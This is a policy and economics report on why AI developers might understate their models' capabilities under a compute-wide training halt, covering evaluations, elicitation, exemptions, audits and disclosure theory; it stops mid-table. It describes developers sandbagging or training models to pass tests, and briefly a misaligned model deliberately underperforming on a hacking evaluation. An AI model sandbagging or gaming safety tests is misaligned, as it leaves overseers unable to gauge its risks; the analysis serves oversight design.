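# Developers' incentives to understate their models' capabilities when a scale-wide AI halt looms

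## What a scale-wide halt is and who knows what a model can do

A *scale-wide halt* stops every developer working at or above a given scale from training AI models, not only the developer whose model triggered it. Scale usually means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^25 operations, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used in a regulatory framework it proposed in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply only to developers that train above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

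A *crossing* triggers the halt. It is a finding that one developer's model has reached a capability that the rule treats as dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Most existing plans for a crossing apply only to the developer whose model crossed. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these plans as if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development if it has to. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published frameworks of this kind for their own models.

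When only the developer that crossed the threshold has to stop, its rivals go on training and gain ground. Under a scale-wide halt, the rivals must stop too, although nobody has found anything dangerous in their models. These *non-crossing developers* may then seek an *exemption*, which releases a developer from the halt if it shows that its model is below the threshold. A scale-wide halt with exemptions therefore gives every developer at that scale a motive to look less capable, whereas a rule that stops one developer at a time gives that motive mainly to developers near the threshold.

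### The coordinated pausing scheme

An early and detailed design for a halt that spreads from one developer to others comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models, roughly those close to or beyond the most capable existing ones, for dangerous capabilities.
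2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, which here means that it shows the dangerous capability, its developer pauses. It stops training and fine-tuning the model, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause the same activities for their own similar models.
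4. During the pause the first developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. The others take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might sensibly sit higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on what "similar" means. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria but don't choose among them. A scale-wide halt uses compute. That is simple to apply, but two models trained with the same compute can differ in architecture, size and training data, so a developer who wants to keep training will have an obvious argument that its model isn't similar.

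Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who does the testing and who holds power over the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement (a contract) | An outside auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
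| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the most feasible version but would prefer any of the others. A contract binds its parties, but a developer can still breach it and pay the fine, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to pause. They think the mutual auditor is close to the best balance, because the same people would run the same tests with the same thresholds on everyone's models. They also think a legal requirement should come eventually. It would secure the highest compliance, but laws take time, developers may lobby for weaker ones, and a regulator may have its own reasons not to enforce them.

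Alaga and Schuett warn that in the voluntary version, which has no independent tester, developers can, "intentionally or not", run evaluations in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They later describe a stronger form of the problem, in which a developer trains a model to reliably pass the tests even if it is dangerous. As defences, they suggest private test questions, some secrecy about method, and long evaluations with human testers that a developer cannot quickly rehearse.

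The second warning is that some developers might instead want to trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a lagging developer might do this to catch up, under an arrangement with several auditors where any failed evaluation from any auditor stops everyone. They add elsewhere that a leader might also dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back. The incentive therefore varies between developers and over time, so a regulator cannot assume that every report understates a model's capabilities.

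The paper also argues that coordinated pausing creates good incentives because developers, who dislike pauses, will invest in safety research to make sure that their own and other developers' models pass. That may be right, but disliking pauses also gives a developer a reason to test less. The scheme itself doesn't determine which effect is larger, and Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that their case for its benefits rests on plausibility rather than evidence.

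### Where things stand in December 2026

No scale-wide halt is in force. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. The closest legislative text to a scale-wide halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. Neither chamber has passed it, and Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

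The bill's pause would apply as widely as a scale-wide halt, but it would begin without any model crossing a capability threshold. A developer's test results would not affect whether the pause applied to it. The pause would therefore give a developer a reason to understate its compute, but little reason to understate what its models can do. The incentives this report examines arise when a rule applies widely and is triggered by a model's capabilities.

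Leading developers have moved towards such triggers. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made pacing frontier development one of five principles for legislation. Neither would support a general stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

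### What a test can show

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Testers cannot let a model build a real weapon, so they choose safer tasks that stand in for the feared capability. They then connect the model to a *harness*, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The model attempts the tasks, and the testers compare its score with the threshold.

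Each of these stages requires judgment. Karnofsky observes that the companies' early frameworks described their thresholds loosely, with phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", and paired them with fairly easy tests. This did little damage while models failed the easy tests, since a model that fails them is far from the threshold on almost any reading. But passing them doesn't show whether a model has reached the threshold, and a vague threshold leaves a lot of freedom in designing harder tests. Karnofsky's remedy is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions, even if it is difficult and costly. An example is having a model walk an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Cheaper, more practical tests can then be designed around the limit eval.

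Results on even a well-chosen task depend on the tester's skill as well as the model's. *Elicitation* means drawing out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from older models in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a better harness, the model exploited 71% of them with one attempt each and all of them with several.

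Nobody had changed the model, so a regulator who read only the first result would have placed it far below a threshold it could pass. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set only a lower bound on capability, because a failure may reflect either the model's limits or the testers' attempt to elicit the capability. They know of no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the model's best performance.

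An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and the test has a *specificity* of 0.99, so it wrongly flags one in a hundred models below the threshold. Careful testers might reach a *sensitivity* of 0.9, catching nine in ten models above the threshold, while careless testers might reach 0.3.

| Sensitivity | Chance the model is above, after the test reports "above" | Chance the model is above, after the test reports "below" |
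|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 41% |

A report of "above" means almost the same thing whoever ran the test, but the meaning of a report of "below" depends heavily on how hard the developer tried. A regulator who does not know this cannot tell whether the remaining risk is 9% or 41%.

Negative results can still be informative. Karnofsky points out that if a model does badly on a prerequisite for a dangerous task, it probably can't do the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse by people if they were better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, for instance because they can retrain it and attackers cannot. They doubt that current testing meets this standard. Both arguments assume that the tester really tried, and both are hardest to make for models close to the threshold, which may well include those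 of developers seeking an exemption.

### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Four kinds of information sit mainly with the developer.

- *Unreleased models.* A developer may use a model internally for months before the public sees it, and it can study versions that never go on sale. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that government and independent testers mostly examined models with the safeguards already on. Such a model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, and the refusal can look like inability. Practice has changed a little since then: Anthropic has begun to work with *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with access like an employee's.
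- *Test effort.* The developer knows how many people worked on a test, for how long and with which tools. Published accounts can be very thin. Bowen and colleagues cite Meta's public statement on its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1, a single sentence reporting no meaningful uplift for malicious actors, which left open whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards.
- *Failed and discarded runs.* A developer can test a model twenty times with different prompts and harnesses and publish one score. It also knows about the models it trained and abandoned. An outsider who sees the one score cannot tell whether it came from the best attempt or the worst.
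- *Training compute.* This figure decides whether a scale-wide halt covers a developer at all. It may be the easiest of the four to check, at least where a developer rents its machines, because the cloud provider has records of its own.

Developers also know little about one another's models. AI companies typically treat measurements from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. When OpenAI published its own in November 2026, no comparable figures from other companies were available. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* describes making such decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. A developer caught in a scale-wide halt would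 similarly be unable to see how thoroughly its rivals had tested their models before claiming to be below the threshold.

### Sandbagging and the three responses

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test, and writers on AI use the word for both models and developers. Barnett and Thiergart describe a misaligned model that recognises a test for hacking ability and does badly on purpose, so that its developer takes too few precautions. A developer sandbags by arranging for its model to score below what the developer knows or suspects it can do. From here on, the word refers to the developer unless the text names the model.

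The regulator receives the same low number whether the model or the developer is holding back, but the remedies differ. If the model is holding back, the developer is deceived too and has reason to help find out. Further training on the task may reveal the ability, though Barnett and Thiergart expect this to fail for abilities that no human can demonstrate. If the developer is holding back, the people best placed to investigate have something to hide, so the regulator needs access, documents or whistleblowers. The two can also combine, as in Alaga and Schuett's stronger version of the Goodhart problem, where a developer trains its model to fail certain tests.

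A developer that wants to escape a scale-wide halt has three main options. It can *underreport*, stating a lower capability level when it has evidence that its model is at or near the threshold. It can *under-elicit*, testing with too little effort to show what the model can do, so that it never gets an unwelcome result. Or it can *dispute comparability*, reporting its own results accurately but arguing that another company's model crossing the threshold supports no conclusion about its own models.

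Underreporting leaves a gap between a company's internal records and its public statements, which an inspector with access to both could find. Under-elicitation leaves no such gap because the developer does not know what the model can do either, so an inspector would have to judge whether the testing was good enough or repeat it. A dispute over whether models are comparable happens in the open and may be sincere, because models of the same scale do differ.

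## Theory of the developer's choice: report, test less, or dispute

A developer's incentive to understate its model's capabilities depends on what it would lose in a halt and on what reporting lower capabilities could change. Nobody has measured those losses because no such halt has happened, but an example with invented numbers can show who would lose what.

### Four developers after a crossing

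Suppose four developers compete and one of them has just crossed the threshold. A *close rival* trains at the same scale, and its model is near the threshold or perhaps past it. A *distant rival* also trains at that scale, but its model is well below the threshold. A *laggard* trains below the covered scale, so the halt doesn't apply to it. The training that the halt would prevent is worth $4 billion each to the crossing developer and the close rival, and $2 billion to the distant rival. A developer that stops also loses customers to those that continue. The table compares each developer's position with a world in which nobody stops.

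| Developer | Halt on the crossing developer alone | Scale-wide halt, no exemptions | Value of an exemption while the others stay halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing developer | −$6.0bn | −$4.5bn | Not available |
| Close rival | +$1.5bn | −$4.5bn | $6.0bn |
| Distant rival | +$0.4bn | −$2.2bn | $3.0bn |
| Laggard | +$0.1bn | +$1.2bn | Not needed |

When the crossing developer stops alone, it loses $4 billion of progress and another $2 billion of business, most of which goes to the close rival. Under a scale-wide halt, only the laggard can take its customers, so the developer loses $4.5 billion in total. The close rival goes from gaining $1.5 billion to losing $4.5 billion, and the distant rival also does worse, but by a smaller amount. The laggard does best, so it may want a pause.

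The numbers are arbitrary except for their order, which follows from the assumptions that stopping hurts a developer and that customers move to whoever keeps improving. Anthropic's conduct fits the second assumption. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, the company promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, then loosened the promise in 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a big lead can lose some ground during a pause without falling behind.

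An exemption also stays valuable whatever the close rival expects the others to do. If they stay halted, an exempt rival gains ground on them. If they win exemptions by understating, an honest rival stands still while they train, which is roughly the position of a developer halted alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the wider race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Anthropic made the same point about a collective pause in the post that the Los Angeles Times covered, calling the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous.

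### What each exemption rule rewards

If the rule allows no exemptions, a capability report filed after the crossing changes nothing. Every developer at the covered scale stops, whether its model is dangerous or harmless. The motive to understate moves to three other places:

- *The first crossing.* Each developer at the covered scale wants the halt not to start, so a developer whose own model is close to the threshold has reason to keep that quiet.
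- *The definition of scale.* A developer can keep a training run just under the line, or argue that some of its computing, such as later fine-tuning, shouldn't count towards the total.
- *The terms of release.* If work resumes once models meet a safety threshold, developers will want that threshold to be easy to meet and the tests for it to be short.

A halt without exemptions also discourages the people best placed to notice a hidden crossing from reporting it. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) starts from the observation that firms have a reason to test one another's products, because exposing a violation can get a competitor's product blocked from sale. The same incentive exists when a halt applies to only one developer. In the example above, the close rival gains $1.5 billion if it exposes another developer's crossing. Under a scale-wide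 halt, exposing the crossing costs the rival $4.5 billion, and only the laggard, which probably knows least about the frontier, still gains by reporting it.

Exempting developers on the basis of their own reports rewards them for understating their models' capabilities. The close rival keeps $6 billion by reporting a falsely low number. The distant rival also reports a low number, but an accurate one, and earns $3 billion. The regulator cannot tell the two apart, so the honest developer gets no credit for its honesty and will want someone to verify the reports.

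Exemption by audit gives it that check. The distant rival should welcome a strict audit, apart from the small chance of a false alarm, because its model will pass and the close rival's may not. For a developer above the threshold, understating now helps only if the audit misses it. An audit also restores the motive to inform on competitors, since every developer still under the halt would like to see a competitor's false exemption withdrawn. In Plambeck and Taylor's model, competitors test less once a regulator runs its own tests, and firms may then put less work into meeting the standard. But competitors in that model can test the product themselves, whereas an unreleased AI model isn't on sale, so there is less private testing for a regulator to crowd out.

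### When an audit deters

The break-even point takes one line of algebra. Let V be the value of continuing, F the fine, and q the probability that the regulator detects an understatement. A developer that admits its model is above the threshold stops, and that outcome counts as zero. If it understates instead, it keeps V with probability 1 − q. With probability q the regulator halts it and fines it F. Its expected gain is

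(1 − q)V − qF,

which is positive whenever q is below V/(V + F).

Suppose the close rival, whose V is $6 billion, has a turnover of $50 billion and faces a fine of 3% of it, or $1.5 billion. The European Union's AI Act sets 3% as the ceiling for general-purpose models. V/(V + F) is then 6/7.5, so the regulator must catch at least 80% of understatements to make telling the truth the better choice. If V doubles to $12 billion and the fine stays the same, the required detection rate rises to 89%. The formula can also be rearranged to give the fine needed at each detection rate.

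| Probability of detection | Fine needed to deter | Share of a $50bn turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.7bn | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | $1.5bn | 3% |
| 0.5 | $6bn | 12% |
| 0.3 | $14bn | 28% |

The probability of detection, q, is the share of applicants the regulator audits multiplied by the audit's sensitivity. Auditing every applicant with a sensitivity of 0.9 puts q above the 0.8 threshold. If the regulator audits only half of them equally well, q falls to 0.45, and understating is worth about $2.6 billion on average. Auditing everyone with a sensitivity of 0.3 deters even less, because q is then only 0.3. A fine capped at a few percent of turnover adds little in this range, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from the audit.

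The formula assumes that the developer has a single owner who cares only about average returns. A cautious board, or executives who faced prison, would stop understating at a lower chance of detection than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the regulator can prove the offence. If the regulator finds that a model is above the threshold but can't show that the developer knew, it can end the exemption but may not be able to collect the fine. If it can't, F is zero and V/(V + F) equals 1, so understating is profitable unless detection is certain. This gives developers an incentive to avoid finding out whether their models are above the threshold.

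### Choosing not to know

Economists worked out this logic for product safety, where a seller can pay to test its product and the law may or may not require it to publish the results. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical. Without a duty to disclose, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so a seller that can test cheaply does better to test and publish the result. With the duty in force, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, because the law would have forced it to publish any result.

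Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, put a price on the knowledge. Write h for the expected harm from a product and π(h) for the firm's profit once buyers know h. Under a duty to disclose, learning h is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h]),

the firm's average profit across all possible results, minus its profit when buyers simply assume average harm. Without the duty, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. It therefore earns more from testing, and more firms pay to test. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a strong enough chilling effect would make a disclosure duty self-defeating, because firms would have little left to disclose.

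Testing still has some value in their market even under the duty, since a firm that knows its product's risk can choose a better price. The developer gets no such benefit. Before any crossing, it may train unless a test shows danger, so testing can only leave its position unchanged or stop it from training. Suppose it thinks there is a one in five chance that its model is above the threshold, and it would lose $4.5 billion in the resulting halt. Running a perfect test and reporting the outcome would then cost it $0.9 billion on average, in addition to the cost of the test itself.

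After a crossing, the default changes, and a developer that wants an exemption has to produce evidence. Refusing to test gets it nothing, so it will test, but it will prefer a weak test. With the same one-in-five chance, a specificity of 0.99 and a V of $6 billion, the developer can expect to keep about $4.9 billion if the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, and about $5.6 billion if the sensitivity is 0.3. It therefore gains roughly $720 million from careless testing without reporting any false numbers.

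The developer will also care which kind of test it takes. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who don't know the quality of what they sell and can choose how to test it. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose. A "below the threshold" certificate would suit a developer whose model is near the threshold, since it would hide how close the model was. DeMarzo and colleagues also found that a planner could get more information from such a market by raising the certification standard. For a halt, that would mean exempting only models that are below the threshold by a clear margin.

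The obvious remedy for strategic ignorance is a duty to test, but a rule has to name particular tests, and a firm can stop once it has done them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure duties would do no damage if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms find out, but they doubt that it can. They give examples of real testing duties. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and they needn't test the toxicity of the smoke. A fixed list of capability tests would have the same weakness, and to a greater degree, because the score depends so much on the harness and the effort put into testing.

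Liability might do better. Polinsky and Shavell find that when a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, it has its own incentive to learn the risk, and a disclosure duty no longer affects how much it tests. This depends on the firm being able to pay. A halt is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a developer can't fully compensate for one that costs more than the company is worth.

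These results are not an argument against disclosure duties. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. Both papers weigh the cost of testing against its benefit to buyers. A regulator looking for dangerous capabilities probably cares much more about missing one than about a developer's testing budget, so the chilling effect on testing deserves more weight for a halt than in an ordinary market.

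A developer is never completely ignorant of its model's capabilities, because its staff see training measurements and use the model every day. It resembles an owner who knows something about an asset before investigating it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure does not produce the ideal outcome in that case, although it does when both sides start equally ignorant. The developers with the worst suspicions have the most to lose from a test, so a regulator can treat a decision not to test as a sign of danger. Polinsky and Shavell make the equivalent point about buyers, who should infer more than average harm from a firm's decision not to test if firms start out with different beliefs.

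### Why silence does not give a developer away

An older and more hopeful theory holds that firms can't gain by hiding what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because anyone can open the box afterwards, but it can be vague or say nothing. If it says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If it says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague or silent, so it tells the full truth. Economists call this *unravelling*: the best sellers reveal their quality first, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent.

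Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for games of persuasion, and gave a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. The regulator should treat gaps with extreme scepticism, assuming that the firm withholds only very unfavourable information. The firm's best reply is to disclose everything. For a scale-wide halt, that would mean treating every developer that doesn't disclose its results as above the threshold. The distant rival would disclose at once, the next safest developer would follow, and the close rival would soon be conspicuous for not disclosing.

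Two of the conditions behind this result fail for AI models. The first is that the firm can prove its good news. Grossman's seller can prove that there are *at least* so many apples by producing them, but a developer that wants an exemption has to show that its model can do *at most* so much. A successful test proves that the model has an ability, while a failed one may only show that the testers didn't elicit it, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Even an honest developer with a harmless model may therefore have no conclusive evidence to offer. If the regulator is as sceptical as Milgrom's theory recommends, it will halt that developer too.

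The second condition is that the regulator knows the firm is informed, because Milgrom's result requires a decision-maker who can detect any withholding. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the firm's future earnings, and a large literature followed. Its central idea, according to Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, is that some sellers have nothing to report and can't prove it. Buyers therefore can't assume that every silent seller is hiding something, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

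A simple example shows how much untested developers help others hide bad results. Suppose the danger scores of developers' models are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half of the developers have tested and know their score, the other half haven't, and the regulator can't tell which are which. Each developer wants the regulator to think its score is as low as possible. In equilibrium, the regulator assigns every silent developer a score of about 59. Developers who know their score publish it if it is below 59 and stay silent if it is above. About 71% of the silent developers haven't tested, and their scores average 50. The rest are hiding scores that average 79. On average, the regulator's estimate is too high for the first group and much too low for the second.

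If only one developer in ten is uninformed, the cut-off rises to 76, and fewer developers can hide their results. If all are informed, it reaches 100 and Grossman's result holds again. A credible duty to test therefore helps a regulator both by producing results and by reducing the number of developers who can plausibly claim to have none.

Regulators also have tools that apple buyers lack. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm is ignorant, but they note that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Regulators can use these powers to uncover only results that exist, so stronger inspection of records may lead developers to under-elicit capabilities instead of underreporting them.

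Heavier penalties can also reduce disclosure. In Dye's model, a seller who withholds an estimate must compensate the buyers if someone finds out. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of detection rises. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an item they know nothing about. The result doesn't transfer directly to false capability reports, because a fine would go to the state rather than to a buyer, but it is a reason not to assume that higher penalties always produce more candour.

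### What a dispute over comparability costs

Unlike filing a false report, disputing comparability is not an offence and carries no fine. If the argument succeeds, the developer keeps V. If it fails, the developer stops, as it would have done anyway, and pays its lawyers and experts. With a V of $6 billion, even a 20% chance of success is worth $1.2 billion in expectation, so almost any developer with a passable argument will make it, and those who believe it will argue the same way as those who don't.

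At a detection rate of 0.8, a false report is worth nothing on average. Better audits should therefore shift developers from false reports to disputes.

Whether a developer may keep training while its case is pending matters almost as much as the verdict. If a halt lasts a year and the value of continuing builds up evenly, each month of training is worth $500 million to the close rival. A developer that may train until the regulator decides will want a long and complicated proceeding, while one that must stop in the meantime will want a quick one and will hand over evidence faster.

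### Fear of tougher rules later

So far the developer has faced one decision about one halt. A real regulator would keep adjusting its thresholds, and developers would know that what they showed this year could be used to set next year's rule. Weitzman (1979), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, analysed this problem for economic planning, where planners almost everywhere use current performance to set future targets. An enterprise must then weigh the reward for doing well now against the harder target that follows. In the classic case, which Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, a Soviet factory that met its plan got a higher target for the following years, so its manager had less reason to try.

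Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, define the effect more generally as someone in authority using what a subordinate's early actions reveal to the subordinate's later disadvantage, where no enforceable long-term contract prevents it. An AI regulator fits this description. If a developer shows that a model trained with 10^25 operations can do something alarming, the regulator may lower the covered scale. If a developer gets more out of its model with a clever harness, the regulator may use that harness in the next official test. If a developer fixes its model quickly during a halt, the regulator may ask for more before release. Each possibility gives even a developer safely below today's threshold a reason to hold back, which the simple payoff model leaves out.

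A regulator could weaken the effect by promising not to tighten the rules for some years. That promise would be hard to keep, and perhaps unwise to make, because the purpose of testing is to learn where the danger lies.

Japan's energy standard for televisions is a closer comparison to AI than a planned economy is, because the firms competed and their current products explicitly determined the future minimum standard. Amano and Ohashi (2018) studied this programme in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* and identified two opposed motives. A looser standard gives a firm more room to differentiate its products, but the firm may benefit from a tighter one if it raises rivals' costs by more than its own. An AI developer confident of meeting a strict safety threshold could likewise gain by showing what models can do.

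In an earlier paper on the programme, Amano (2015) found evidence that firms are more likely to hold quality down when they have similar costs or when the market is concentrated. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, because a handful of companies buy similar chips and train at similar scale. Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In the published version of their paper, Charness and colleagues observed substantial ratchet effects among experimental firms and workers when there was no competition, and almost none once they introduced it. However, the firm that raised the requirements in the experiment was part of the labour market. Developers compete for customers, but under a national halt they would face a single regulator, which they could escape only by moving abroad or shrinking below the covered scale.

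### What pulls the other way

Developers that look weak also risk losing customers, who buy the more capable model, and investors, who back the company that seems to be ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026 while promoting Mythos, a model it says can find and exploit security flaws. A company in that position would find it awkward to tell a regulator that its models were not especially capable. A false report, if exposed, can also damage the trust of customers, governments and the company's own staff.

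Both forces fit into the earlier formula. Let B be the business a developer loses by appearing less capable, whether or not anyone catches the understatement, and R the further damage if the regulator exposes it. Understating then pays only when q is below (V − B)/(V + F + R). With V at $6 billion and F at $1.5 billion, as before, the level of detection needed to deter understating falls quickly as B and R grow.

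| Assumption | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Fine only | 0.80 |
| Looking less capable costs $2bn | 0.53 |
| Exposure costs a further $4.5bn | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.33 |

These figures are also invented, and whether B and R are really that large is an empirical question. A developer can get around B by advertising one ability and playing down another. Few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a low score on a biological weapons test loses the developer almost no sales. But an attacker and a paying client can both use a model's cyber skills to find flaws, and investors prize the ability to automate AI research. The commercial incentive to report honestly should therefore be strongest for cyber and research thresholds and weakest for biological ones. Confidential reporting weakens this incentive further, because customers and investors never see the low score.

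Leaks raise q directly. If an audit catches 60% of understatements and staff expose half of those it misses, the overall detection rate is 80%, the break-even figure in the first row. Some employees might be willing to leak. Axios reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. But signing a public petition is much safer than exposing one's employer, and staff who own shares would lose money in a halt.

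Leaks also do little against under-elicitation. An employee who suspects that the team stopped testing too soon can leak only an opinion about how much more the model could have done, unless someone wrote down why they stopped.

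## Theory of the regulator's inference from one developer's crossing

A regulator that understands these incentives will discount a developer's claim to be below the threshold and look for other evidence. If another developer has already crossed the threshold, the regulator knows that a model of the same scale has the dangerous capability. Frontier developers use similar amounts of compute and draw on much of the same published research, so one developer's result is some evidence about another's. The regulator needs this evidence most when developers' own reports are poor and it cannot audit their models well, but the strategic behaviour that creates this need also makes the evidence less accurate.

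### What a report of "below" is worth after a crossing

Suppose developer A's model crosses the threshold and outside testers confirm the result. Developer B has trained a model at the same scale. The regulator had put the probability that B's model was above the threshold at 0.2, and now puts it at 0.6. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

B then reports that its model is below the threshold. Its test has a specificity of 0.95 and, if B tests honestly, a sensitivity of 0.8. If B understates, whether by testing carelessly or by leaving out bad results, it reports "below" for four in five dangerous models, an effective sensitivity of 0.2.

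Bayes' rule gives the new probability. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the model is above the threshold divided by the probability that it is below:

odds after the report = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A's crossing raised B's odds sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. An honest report of "below" multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.24, close to the 0.2 it was before A crossed. An understated report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, and lowers the probability only to 0.56.

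| Evidence that B is below | Sensitivity | Probability B is above, after A's crossing | Probability B is above, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Understated report | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Independent audit | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Very good audit | 0.99 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column measures how much the regulator's final view depends on A's crossing. That dependence doubles when B goes from honest reporting to understating, and nearly disappears when a good audit replaces B's report.

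In practice the regulator doesn't know whether B's report is honest. If it thinks B is equally likely to be honest or to understate, the effective sensitivity is 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.44. An honest B with a harmless model therefore looks almost twice as risky as its test results justify, because other developers in its position might have lied.

Suppose the regulator grants an exemption only when the probability is below 0.10. After A's crossing, the audit needs a sensitivity above about 0.93, whereas 0.58 would be enough without the crossing. If the audit's sensitivity lies between those two figures, B fails only because the regulator takes A's crossing into account. Above 0.93, B passes whether or not the regulator considers what A's result implies about B. Only experiments can show whether real auditors reach a sensitivity of 0.93.

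Below 0.58, B fails either way, so a strict regulator can reject an understated report without the crossing, but a more lenient one needs it. If the standard were 0.3, an understated report would clear B without the crossing, at 0.17, but not after it, at 0.56.

### The case against relying on inference

If the probability that B's model has crossed the threshold is 0.6, four in ten developers in B's position have models below it. A halt based on inference alone stops those developers because of another developer's result.

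A regulator that looks only at scale and at A's crossing may also discourage precautions. Suppose one developer removed papers on pathogens from its training data to make its model less dangerous. The regulator would treat that developer the same as if it had left them in, so next time the developer may not bother to remove them.

The regulator has to weigh this against the harm of letting a dangerous model through. Under the 0.10 standard, a regulator acting at exactly 0.10 would halt nine harmless models for each dangerous one. If it is indifferent at that point, it must regard missing one dangerous model as nine times as bad as wrongly halting one harmless model. The table applies that weighting to 1,000 imaginary developers in B's position, 600 of them above the threshold and 400 below.

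| Rule after A's crossing | Dangerous models still training | Harmless models halted | Total cost, if a miss counts nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt A only | 600 | 0 | 5,400 |
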